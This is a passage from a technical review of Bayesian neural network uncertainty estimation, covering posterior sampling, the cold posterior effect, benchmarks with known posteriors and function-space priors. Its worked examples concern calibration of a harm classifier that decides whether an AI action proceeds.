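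Fisher and Marzouk first drew 200,000 random parameter settings for networks with one hidden layer. With 10 input variables, up to 98% of the settings contributed noticeably to the prediction. With more inputs, and about as many training examples as hidden units, a single setting often dominated the prediction. Because random draws can miss good settings, they then constructed 1,000 settings that all explained the training data equally well. These still made distinct predictions for new inputs, so the posterior predictive distribution had several separate peaks, and an approximation built around only one peak is overconfident.

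They then increased the size of the training set, the number of inputs and the width of the network in proportion. The predictive distribution did not narrow, and for a given ratio of width to data its variance grew. A likely reason is that the number of weights grows faster than the data. A network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units has 10,100 weights, or 144 for each of 70 training examples. A network with 1,000 of each has about a million weights, or 1,430 for each of 700 examples. This matches Freedman's warning that the data must be plentiful relative to the parameters.

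The result is numerical and depends on a prior that Fisher and Marzouk built from equally good settings. With the random settings, but not the constructed ones, they saw signs that the predictions narrow as data accumulate. If a harm classifier behaved like the constructed case, the harm probability under its exact posterior could stay at 0.012 no matter how much the network and its data grew together, and the system would always stop.

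## Experiments in which the right answer is known or nearly known

A Bayesian neural network may output a bad probability because of its model (the prior and likelihood) or because of the approximation that replaces the exact posterior. An ordinary benchmark doesn't show which is responsible, because it only compares final predictions with outcomes. To separate the two, some researchers use enough computation to get close to the exact posterior, so that most of the remaining error comes from the model. Others generate the data themselves, so they can compare a method's output with the true probabilities or the correct posterior.

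### Sampling the posterior of a modern network

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of a kind that people used in practice. They trained one, the 20-layer image classifier ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 categories. They removed batch normalisation and data augmentation from it, two common training techniques, because neither is compatible with a proper likelihood. The other network classified film reviews as positive or negative.

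The sampler ran on 512 specialised chips. Each sample for CIFAR-10 took about an hour and 70,000 steps, and every step used the whole training set. Three separate runs, or chains, produced 720 networks in total. Producing them took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training, about 2,400 times as much as the same study's ensemble of 50 networks.

Nobody can prove that such a sampler has reached the exact posterior, so the right answer is only nearly known. As a check, Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. The two nearly matched for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. Some individual weights differed greatly between chains, which matters less because different weights can produce the same predictions.

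The table shows results for CIFAR-10. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities two methods give to any group of categories, averaged over the test images. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo itself, the last two columns compare one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Same top answer as the sampler | Total variation from the sampler |
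|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

On ordinary images, the near-exact posterior had the best accuracy and log score of these methods. The ensemble came closer to it than mean-field inference did, which supports Wilson and Izmailov's claim that ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging.

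A more faithful posterior made the predictions more accurate but not better calibrated. The single network had the worst expected calibration error, and the other methods were roughly level. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was somewhat underconfident, while the ensemble and mean-field inference had calibration curves closer to the diagonal.

The individual sampled networks were often badly overconfident. For some photographs, they alternated between giving the correct category a probability near 1 and near 0, and only their average was reasonable. Averaging too few samples can therefore miss rare harms. Suppose 0.2% of the posterior consists of networks that give an action a harm probability of 1, and the rest give it 0. The exact average is 0.002, but 720 independent samples have a 24% chance of including none of the networks that predict harm, making the estimate zero.

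### Exact averaging on corrupted images

The corrupted images in the table come from CIFAR-10-C, which alters the ordinary test photographs in ways such as blurring or adding noise, at five intensities. On these images the near-exact posterior did worse than the ensemble and mean-field inference, and at high intensities it also did worse than a single network. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for ordinary training.

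A safety system could tolerate a loss of accuracy if its confidence fell too, because it could then stop or ask a person. Izmailov and colleagues found mixed results for expected calibration error across the corruptions, so a safety system can't rely on this happening. The same networks were slightly better than the ensemble at detecting entirely unfamiliar kinds of image. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. For photographs of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.88 for these networks, 0.85 for the ensemble and 0.99 for a specialised detector.

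A companion paper by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explains the poor accuracy. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, many pixels near the border are black in every training image, which means that their value is zero. Let $w_k$ be the weight that connects pixel $x_k$ to a hidden unit in the first layer. If $x_k$ is always zero, $w_k$ has no effect on the likelihood, so under a prior that treats the weights as independent

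$$p(w_k\mid D)=p(w_k)$$

The posterior therefore keeps the random weights of the prior. Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes $w_k$ to zero because nothing in the data counteracts the penalty.

Suppose a ReLU unit is connected to 100 such pixels by weights with a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and noise raises them all to 1. Their combined contribution to the unit's input then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the other pixels contribute nothing, the ordinary network's unit still outputs 0, but the average output over the posterior is 0.40 because the ReLU replaces negative inputs with 0. In a model that is linear in its weights, the positive and negative contributions would cancel in the average.

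The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data, even if each input varies. In a convolutional network, it happens when such a sum is constant across all the small patches that the filters process. The researchers found that sampled weights along nearly constant directions had almost exactly their prior distribution. Adding noise along these directions greatly reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average but hardly affected the ordinary network.

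This also explains why adding noise to an image does more damage than rotating or shifting it. Noise breaks the constant relations between pixels, which rotation and shifting mostly preserve. In tests of a small convolutional network on MNIST, the Bayesian version with one heavy-tailed prior did no better than random guessing on foggy or brightened digits, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

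Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is trained in the ordinary way, and SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout also stay close to ordinary training. These methods are robust partly because training penalizes large weights. Without the penalty, the weights on dead pixels would keep their random starting values.

### A prior based on the training inputs

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the first layer that counters this, called EmpCov. With $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the training inputs, it is

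$$p(w)=\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. In a direction where the training inputs never vary, $\Sigma$ adds nothing, so the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001 in the example above, the average output of the hidden unit is 0.04 instead of 0.40. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

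EmpCov improved accuracy on most of the corruptions, especially noise, and made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles. But on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average still did worse than ordinary training, and the convolutional network on MNIST needed a second special prior before it improved much.

For a safety decision, though, ignoring an input that never varied in training can be the wrong response. Suppose a harm classifier has an input that is 1 if an action deletes backups, and no action in the training data did. For a new action that does, the rest of the network gives an output of −8 before the sigmoid, which is a harm probability of 0.0003. If the input's weight keeps a prior standard deviation of 3, the average harm probability rises to 0.012, and a system that stops above 0.001 will stop. With a prior standard deviation of 0.01, the probability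 stays at 0.0003 and the system acts. The random weights that ruin accuracy on noisy digits are useful here because they make the networks disagree when an input changes for the first time. EmpCov is a good choice only if the new variation is irrelevant, and the training data cannot show whether it is.

### The cold posterior effect

A year before the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that Bayesian networks predict better when the posterior is made artificially sharp. They raised it to a power:

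$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\bigl[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}$$

At a temperature of $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A "cold" posterior has $T<1$, which amounts to counting every training example $1/T$ times and narrowing the prior. SafeBayes, Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy for wrong models, instead gives the data less weight.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior did worse than a single conventionally trained network. Temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved accuracy, log score, Brier score and calibration error. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Earlier papers had also reported good results with cold posteriors, though at least one did so because of a programming mistake.

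Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler on a problem with a known answer. They drew the true function from the prior of a small network, so $T=1$ is provably best on average. Both their sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which needs more computation, did best at $T=1$. This made the prior the main suspected cause of the effect on real data. Much as in Wilson and Izmailov's experiment, random ResNet-20 networks drawn from the prior each put most images into the same few categories. Changing the prior variance did not remove the effect, and in a test with simpler networks, the effect was stronger for larger ones.

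Izmailov and colleagues blamed data augmentation, which here meant adding randomly flipped or shifted copies of the training images. They reran Wenzel and colleagues' code with and without augmentation, using two kinds of normalisation.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at $T=1$ | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
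| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling the posterior helped only with data augmentation, possibly because the altered copies provide extra evidence that the ordinary likelihood does not count. If the copies of each original were worth five independent images, a temperature of 0.2 would be about right. But *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) cites the objection that altered copies of an image are not independent of it, so counting them is not enough to set the temperature.

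Wenzel and colleagues did not use augmentation on the film reviews, so it cannot explain their result there. The sampler's settings may explain it instead. Using the same code with its default settings, Izmailov and colleagues reached 85.5% accuracy at $T=1$, compared with the 81% originally reported. In their own Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs on the reviews, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log score, though colder posteriors had slightly lower calibration error.

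Laurence Aitchison proposed another explanation, based on how labels are selected, in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020). Benchmark designers often keep only images with clear labels. If three people label each image and the designers keep it only when all three agree, each label carries roughly the evidence of three, and a temperature of about one third would reflect this. Similarly, Adlam, Snoek and Smith argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) that the usual priors allow for much more randomness in the labels than clean benchmarks contain, and that cooling can bring the model closer to what people believe about such data.

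*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) tested these explanations separately. Artificial curation could produce the effect, but a real curated dataset did not show it. Data augmentation could also produce it but was not required, and a bad prior alone was enough. The paper concludes that the effect probably has no single cause and no simple fix.

Later work has mostly supported this conclusion. One proposed common factor is underfitting, in which the posterior average fits even the training data poorly. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) cites a paper whose title states that there is no cold posterior effect without underfitting. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures improved performance in Bayesian Q-learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) studied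 models that generate data and found that the best temperature was cold for narrow priors and warm for wide ones.

Cooling can also compensate for a poor approximation. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) studies a variational approximation for linear networks. Beyond a certain width, the best approximation of this kind has no active hidden units, and its predictions return to the prior as if there had been no data. The paper then examines how this changes if the temperature falls as the network gets wider.

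Odgers and colleagues show that a suitable temperature below 1 can make mean-field predictions match the exact ones near the data, but add that unfamiliar inputs may need a temperature above 1. In the earlier example with two weights, a temperature of about 0.5 corrects the mean-field variance along the data, and a temperature of about 100 corrects it in the other direction.

Tuning the temperature on ordinary test data may therefore remove the disagreement between networks that a safety system needs. The two networks from the beginning give harm probabilities of 0.001 and 0.009, with a weighted average of 0.003. At $T=0.1$, the odds favoring the first network rise from 3:1 to $3^{10}$:1, or about 59,000:1, and the average falls to 0.001. If harm is 500 times as bad as stopping, the threshold is 0.002, so the system stops under the ordinary posterior but acts under the cold one.

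### Artificial data with known probabilities

For real photographs, nobody knows the true probability of each label. Grefsrud and colleagues avoided this problem by generating points in a plane from two overlapping classes. They gave each class a known distribution of distances from the centre and chose each point's direction at random, so they could calculate the true class probability everywhere.

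The experiment used six methods, trained on between 250 and 10,000 points. Four used neural networks: an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified training objective, Monte Carlo dropout, and evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs a distribution over probabilities. The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, which estimates the density of each class across the plane.

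All six were reasonably well calibrated where training data were plentiful, and they improved with more data. The tests on unfamiliar inputs used points several times farther from the centre than nearly all the training data, and then points about ten times farther still. On these points, the neural networks with ReLU units gave probabilities near 0 or 1, mostly with almost no disagreement, while the Gaussian process stayed near 0.5 and reported high uncertainty. An extensive search over network sizes and training settings did not fix this problem in the neural networks. Settings that made their probabilities less extreme usually also made them worse on familiar data. S-shaped units helped only sometimes.

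In one of the two main datasets, the neural networks' predictions in the sparse outer part of the test data happened to be almost exactly right, because the true probability continued in the direction of their extrapolation. The Gaussian process's predictions moved towards 0.5 and were less well calibrated there. In the other dataset, the neural networks were wrong in the same region. The Gaussian process's more cautious predictions can therefore make calibration worse, depending on how the true function behaves where there are few training data.

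Grefsrud and colleagues also tested two identical classes, for which the correct probability is 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the two ensembles and dropout gave probabilities that varied greatly with direction and training settings. Evidential deep learning could produce 0.5, but with an uncertainty close to zero, which would imply strong evidence that the classes were equally likely. The Gaussian process had the same problem after its kernel was fitted to the data. Only the Dirichlet process mixture gave both a probability near 0.5 and a high uncertainty.

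### A benchmark with known posteriors

A tester who knows the true function can check a model's predictions, but needs the correct posterior to judge how uncertain the model should have been given its limited data. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that provides this posterior. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets, on subjects such as wine and concrete, and replaced the outcomes with artificial ones. They drew each true function from a known prior and added noise of known size. Conditioning that prior on the training data gives the correct, or reference, posterior.

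The experiments used three kinds of prior (Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small Bayesian neural networks), four patterns of noise, and two ways of covering the input space with training data. Combined with the 13 datasets, these give 312 tasks, each run with ten random seeds.

Their measure of uncertainty is the expected loss of the prediction that a model actually makes, averaged over all functions that the reference posterior considers plausible. Let $F(x)$ be the value of such a function at input $x$, with reference mean $\bar f(x)$, and let $\hat f(x)$ be the model's prediction. For squared error, the expected loss splits into three parts:

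$$\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[F(x)]}_{\text{reference variance}}+\underbrace{\bigl(\bar f(x)-\hat f(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{deployment gap}}$$

The first part is aleatoric uncertainty, and the other two together are the true epistemic uncertainty. The deployment gap is the error that arises when the model's prediction is off-centre because of a wrong prior, a poor approximation or incomplete training.

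Suppose a model predicts a braking distance of 34 metres, and the predictions of its plausible networks have a standard deviation of 1 metre. Given the same data, the reference posterior has a mean of 40 metres and a standard deviation of 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The true epistemic uncertainty, expressed as a variance, is 3² + (40 − 34)² = 45, while the model's estimate is 1. With noise included, the model's typical error is about 7 metres, but its estimates imply an error of 2.2 metres even if its noise estimate is correct. Most of the discrepancy comes from the deployment gap, which the spread of the networks' predictions does not measure because they can all be wrong in the same direction.

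The researchers tested 17 methods, including linear regression, Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and many neural networks. For each task, they ranked the test inputs by each method's estimated epistemic uncertainty and compared that ranking with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and averages 0 if they are random. The average correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty.

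If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, a method with a correlation of 0.69 orders three out of four random pairs of inputs correctly, and one with a correlation of 0.16 orders 55% correctly. The best methods would help a hospital that passes its most uncertain cases to a doctor, but the worst would hardly help.

The two best methods were a variational form of Gaussian process and SNGP, a neural network with a Gaussian process as its last layer. Every method's epistemic estimates followed the reference variance more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, as one would expect if the estimates omit the deployment gap. Methods did somewhat better when their prior resembled the one used to generate the data, but their ranking was fairly stable across priors, noise patterns and datasets.

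Part of SNGP's success comes from spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its inputs. This helps keep the network from giving different inputs the same features, the weakness of last-layer methods noted earlier. SNGP reached a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for a similar method without spectral normalisation. Adding spectral normalisation to four other methods that rely on a single network's features, including the Laplace approximation and a variant with a function-space prior, raised their correlations by 0.10 to 0.11. It made no difference to ensembles and dropout, where uncertainty comes from disagreement between networks.

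Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty estimates stay separate. For one tree method, the two had a correlation of 1.00, so the second estimate added no information to the ranking. Some correlation is correct, however, because noisy regions are also harder to learn. Noise and reference variance had an average correlation of 0.42.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs as a substitute test

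Most researchers have no reference posterior, so they judge epistemic uncertainty by how well it separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Wizgall and colleagues tested this shortcut by training the 17 methods on white wines and using each method's epistemic uncertainty to pick out red ones.

Most methods detected the red wines well, and the shortcut ranked the methods in nearly the same order as the main benchmark. But red wines are chemically so different from white ones that a simple measure of distance from the training data, with no model, detected them with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers then selected red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, so that only unusual combinations of properties distinguished them.

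| Method | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, similar distances |
|---|---|---|
| Variational Gaussian process | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| SNGP | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Distance alone | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Classifier trained on both kinds | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The methods that did best in the main benchmark now did little better than chance, and deep ensembles came first. The new ranking had essentially no relation to how well the methods estimated true epistemic uncertainty. The classifier trained on both kinds of wine could still recognise the reds. A developer who chose a method based on the first test would not have known that it would fail the second.

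### The limits of small and artificial tasks

All of these experiments are far smaller in scale than the systems whose safety is in question. ResNet-20 was already small in 2021, and the companion study mostly used even simpler networks because its sampler needed so much computation. Wizgall and colleagues could use only small networks for their Bayesian neural network prior, and small networks may favour smoother functions than large ones would. Their benchmark also covers only numerical predictions. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against applying their findings beyond the few datasets they tested.

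A failure on an easy problem is more informative than a success. If an ensemble's predictions show almost no uncertainty far from the data in two dimensions, it would take testing to show that the ensemble behaves better in thousands. Success on artificial data is weaker evidence because the designers chose the prior and the noise and drew the training examples independently, while real data may come from a process that no tested prior resembles.

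These studies also don't test the small probabilities that matter for rare harms. The categories in CIFAR-10 are equally common, and its test set has 10,000 images, so few predictions near 0.001 would be wrong even if the true frequency were several times higher. Rank correlation ignores scale, so a method that underestimates every epistemic variance by a factor of 100 can still have a perfect score, even though a system that stops when the estimated variance exceeds a fixed threshold would almost never stop.

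Measuring the deployment gap also requires knowing the reference posterior, which nobody knows for a system in use. Test drives could show that the braking model's errors are typically around 7 metres instead of the predicted 2.2, but only for the kinds of road they covered.

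## Experiments that change the prior over functions

A wrong prior is one cause of the deployment gap, so a better prior should bring a network's uncertainty estimates closer to its actual errors. The usual prior, an independent normal distribution on each weight, is chosen mostly for convenience. Some researchers have replaced it with other weight distributions, while others start from the functions they consider plausible and look for a prior over weights that produces them.

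### Priors modelled on trained weights

Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, trained ordinary networks on images and examined the resulting weights. In fully connected networks, the weights had heavy tails: very large values were more common than under a normal distribution. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within the same filter were correlated.

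They then built these features into priors. For fully connected networks they used the Laplace and Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal. For convolutional networks they kept the normal distribution but set the correlation between two weights in a filter to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between their positions. Adjacent weights have a correlation of 0.37, and diagonal neighbours 0.24.

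Heavy-tailed priors generally lowered the test error and improved the log score on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs in the same format. Calibration got worse on rotated digits but better for the clothing networks. Out-of-distribution detection hardly changed for the digit networks and got worse for the clothing networks. A developer who chose the prior with the lowest test error could therefore end up with worse calibration or worse detection.

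Heavy-tailed priors also removed the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks, which suggests that the normal prior caused it there. The correlated prior improved classification in ResNet-20 but slightly strengthened the effect.

### Fitting a weight prior to a Gaussian process

More people can say how smooth a function should be, or how far its values should range, than can say what tails a weight distribution should have. A Gaussian process kernel encodes such beliefs about functions directly. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) adjust a weight prior until networks drawn from it resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process.

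They measure the resemblance with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Let $\mathbf f$ be the values of a random function at a set of inputs, called measurement points. The distance is

$$W=\sup_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{process}}[\phi(\mathbf f)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{network}}[\phi(\mathbf f)]$$

where $\phi$ ranges over all functions whose output never changes faster than their input. The fitting procedure repeats four steps:

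1. Draw a set of measurement points.
2. Draw random functions from the Gaussian process and from the network's prior, and evaluate them at those points.
3. Train a small second network to act as $\phi$, making the gap between its two average outputs as large as possible.
4. Adjust the weight prior slightly to shrink that gap.

The simplest version learns one variance for the weights and one for the biases of each layer. A hierarchical version treats the variances as random too, so the training data can still change them. Both versions produce an ordinary weight prior, which works with most samplers.

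The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a 20-layer residual network and for VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network. A lower log score is better.

| Method | Residual network, accuracy | Log score | VGG16, accuracy | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 87.8% | 0.393 | 82.0% | 0.776 |
| Fixed normal prior | 85.3% | 0.498 | 81.5% | 0.581 |
| Fixed normal prior, cold posterior | 87.7% | 0.396 | 82.3% | 0.540 |
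| Fitted normal prior | 86.9% | 0.429 | 83.3% | 0.518 |
| Fixed hierarchical prior | 87.3% | 0.409 | 86.0% | 0.435 |
| Fitted hierarchical prior | 88.2% | 0.381 | 87.0% | 0.413 |

The hierarchical prior fitted to a Gaussian process did best on both networks, but most of the gain on VGG16 came from letting the data adjust the variances. Switching from the fixed normal prior to the fixed hierarchical one, which allows this adjustment, raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. Fitting the hierarchical prior to the Gaussian process added one more point.

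On corrupted images, the residual network with the fitted hierarchical prior beat the ensemble in both accuracy and log score at every corruption intensity. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, a near-exact posterior with a normal prior did worse than an ensemble on such images. The prior may explain part of the difference between these results, though the samplers and ensembles also differed. When Tran and colleagues tested networks trained on digits with images of letters, the networks with fitted priors made more uncertain predictions than those with fixed priors, while the ensemble and the cold posterior tended to be overconfident.

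The fitting procedure also needs little computation and can run on a laptop. For a network with one hidden layer, a search over 6,561 combinations of prior variances found slightly better settings but took almost three months of processor time.

### Learned activations and Mercer kernels

Changing the prior variances of the weights has a limited effect, because the hidden units restrict which kernels a network can approximate. The prior variance of a wide ReLU network grows with the square of the input unless the weights that carry the input are zero, so no useful setting makes the kernel stationary. D'Angelo and Henning point out that cosine units give a nearly stationary kernel, and that units that respond only near a centre do too if their centres are spread over the whole input space. If the centres cluster around the origin, the prior variance vanishes far from it, and the network would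 be almost certain about inputs there even if it had never seen them. For example, with one input and widths of 1 for both the units and the spread of the centres, the variance due to the units at $x=5$ is 0.02% of its value at the origin.

Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, learn the activation functions along with the weight variances. They treat the network's outputs as jointly normal. A version of the Wasserstein distance has an exact formula for normal distributions, so they do not need the second network $\phi$. Learning the activation functions alone did not give a good match, but learning them together with the variances did. A network with one wide hidden layer and simple normal priors then matched or beat the deeper networks of Tran and colleagues on a regression example.

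Alberts and Bilionis avoid fitting altogether. By Mercer's theorem, a kernel is a sum of fixed patterns $\phi_n$ with weights $\lambda_n$:

$$k(x,x')=\sum_n\lambda_n\,\phi_n(x)\,\phi_n(x')$$

Let $c_n(w)$ be the amount of pattern $n$ in the function that a network with weights $w$ computes. The Mercer prior is

$$p(w)\propto\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac12\sum_n\frac{c_n(w)^2}{\lambda_n}\Bigr)$$

For a smooth kernel, rapidly oscillating patterns have a small $\lambda_n$, so the prior penalizes them heavily. A coefficient of 0.5 adds 0.125 to the penalty if $\lambda_n=1$ and 12.5 if $\lambda_n=0.01$. The sampler needs only random estimates of the penalty's gradient, and the computation required for the prior grows in proportion to the number of weights. For the ridgelet prior, an earlier construction with the same aim, it grows with the cube of a layer's width. Numerical evidence suggests that networks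 drawn from the Mercer prior approach the intended process as they get wider, whereas for the ridgelet prior there is a proof of convergence.

### Why the divergence can be infinite

Shengyang Sun and colleagues had proposed a different approach in 2018, functional variational inference, which uses a Gaussian process prior directly while training a Bayesian network. It searches for a distribution $Q$ over functions that maximises

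$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\bigl[\log p(D\mid f)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

The first term rewards fit to the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a function's probability under $Q$ to its probability under the prior $P$, averaged over functions drawn from $Q$. Sun and colleagues proved that this divergence equals the largest divergence across all finite sets of inputs. Since it is impossible to check every set, they averaged over random sets.

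*Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) proved that this divergence is infinite for essentially every standard network if the prior is a Gaussian process with a full-rank covariance at arbitrarily large sets of inputs. For example, the network $f(x)=wx$ has a single weight. Its values at $x=1$ and $x=2$ are $w$ and $2w$, so they always lie on one line in the plane. The Gaussian process spreads its probability over the whole plane and gives that line a probability of zero, so the ratio is infinite for every function the network can produce. A network with a million weights has the same problem at more than a million inputs.

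The divergence between two networks' distributions over functions can also be infinite, as Burt and colleagues proved for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and different widths. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the divergence finite by giving the prior and the approximate posterior the same architecture, but the user then has to specify a prior over weights again.

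Averaging over random sets of inputs can give a finite number, but the average is never larger than the maximum, so it penalises departures from the prior too little. Burt and colleagues tested this on linear models, whose exact posterior is known. The approximate methods overfitted to some degree. Estimating the gradient from samples, as Sun and colleagues did, tended to worsen the match to the exact posterior.

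*Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) fixes the objective by adding a little independent variance to both distributions before comparing them. It also replaces the network with a linear approximation around its average weights, which makes $Q$ a Gaussian process with an explicit covariance.

In the plane, suppose $Q$ has a variance of 1 along the line and 0 across it, while the prior has a variance of 1 in both directions. After adding a variance of $\epsilon$ in every direction, the divergence is

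$$\frac12\left[\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}-1-\ln\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}\right]$$

This is 1.8 for $\epsilon=0.01$ and 11 for $\epsilon=10^{-10}$, and it grows without limit as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. A larger added variance makes the computation more stable but weakens the prior's influence.

### A penalty on functions during training

Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, avoid the divergence by combining a Gaussian process prior with the Laplace approximation. This is the function-space variant that Wizgall and colleagues included in their benchmark with known posteriors. At each training step, the method draws a fresh set $C$ of inputs, called context points, and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

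$$\tfrac12\,\bigl(f(C)-\mu(C)\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma(C,C)^{-1}\bigl(f(C)-\mu(C)\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ is the prior mean and $\Sigma$ is the kernel. Suppose two context points have a prior mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A function that equals 1 at both points has a penalty of 0.53, while a function that equals 1 at one point and −1 at the other has a penalty of 10, because nearby inputs are likely to have similar outputs under the prior.

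After training, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final weights. It then applies the Laplace approximation to the loss, evaluating the penalty at a much larger set of context points. Numerical errors can make some variances extremely large, so a final step removes the directions responsible until no variance at the context points exceeds its prior value.

On a small one-dimensional problem, changing the kernel made the functions visibly smoother, rougher or periodic. Away from the data, the predictions returned to the prior mean and the variance increased, whereas the variance of the ordinary Laplace approximation stayed low. The software package *laplax* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) now includes the method.

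The method shares a weakness of last-layer methods because its posterior can vary only in directions that the trained network's linear approximation allows. If small changes in the weights affect two actions identically, the method gives both the same uncertainty, whichever kernel is used.

### Choosing the context points

All these penalties act only at the inputs where they are evaluated, called context points. Cinquin and colleagues advise choosing context points that cover every input the model could plausibly receive in use. Random points within a range can do this when the model takes only a few numerical inputs, but random pixels look like static, and few real images do.

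The two studies by Cinquin with different co-authors therefore also used KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, as context points. The networks learned to classify either digits or clothing. For each task, the table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and the share of images that a single uncertainty threshold correctly sorted into familiar and unfamiliar. The variational method is the one that uses the regularised divergence.

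| Method | Digits, ECE | Digits, detection | Clothing, ECE | Clothing, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace, characters | 0.002 | 0.977 | 0.018 | 0.994 |
| FSP-Laplace, random pixels | 0.002 | 0.895 | 0.020 | 0.797 |
| Variational, characters | 0.006 | 0.980 | 0.042 | 0.997 |
| Variational, random pixels | 0.002 | 0.921 | 0.020 | 0.853 |
| Laplace, weight prior | 0.013 | 0.907 | 0.014 | 0.801 |
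| Mean-field, weight prior | 0.021 | 0.928 | 0.010 | 0.805 |
| Single network | 0.003 | 0.889 | 0.016 | 0.794 |

With random pixels as context points, FSP-Laplace detected unfamiliar images about as well as the single network. With the characters, its score for the clothing network rose from 0.797 to 0.994. This gain required a collection of real images unlike the training data as well as the kernel, and a developer would need a similar collection for whatever inputs the system might receive. If the context points for a harm classifier are unusual file operations, they may not improve its uncertainty estimate for the first payment request it receives.

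The effects on calibration differed from those on detection. On the clothing data, the variational method with characters had the best detection score but also the highest calibration error in the table, 0.042. Mean-field inference with an ordinary weight prior had the lowest error, 0.010, but a detection score of only 0.805. The weight-prior results also depend on the setup. For a Laplace approximation on the clothing data, Cinquin and Bamler report an error of 0.060, while Cinquin and colleagues found 0.014.

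Cinquin and Bamler also tested detection on 11 datasets of numerical measurements, where uniform random points are a reasonable choice. Their method had the best average rank among the Bayesian networks. On Boston house prices it scored 0.89, compared with 0.56 for mean-field inference and 0.95 for an exact Gaussian process. On the concrete data it scored 0.66, compared with 0.93 for the exact process. The approximation can therefore lose much of the benefit of a good prior.

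### Generalising and noticing novelty

D'Angelo and Henning found that infinitely wide networks detect unfamiliar inputs poorly even with exact inference, so better approximations alone would not solve the problem. They therefore criticise judging new approximations by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs, since this suggests that the exact posterior would detect them well.

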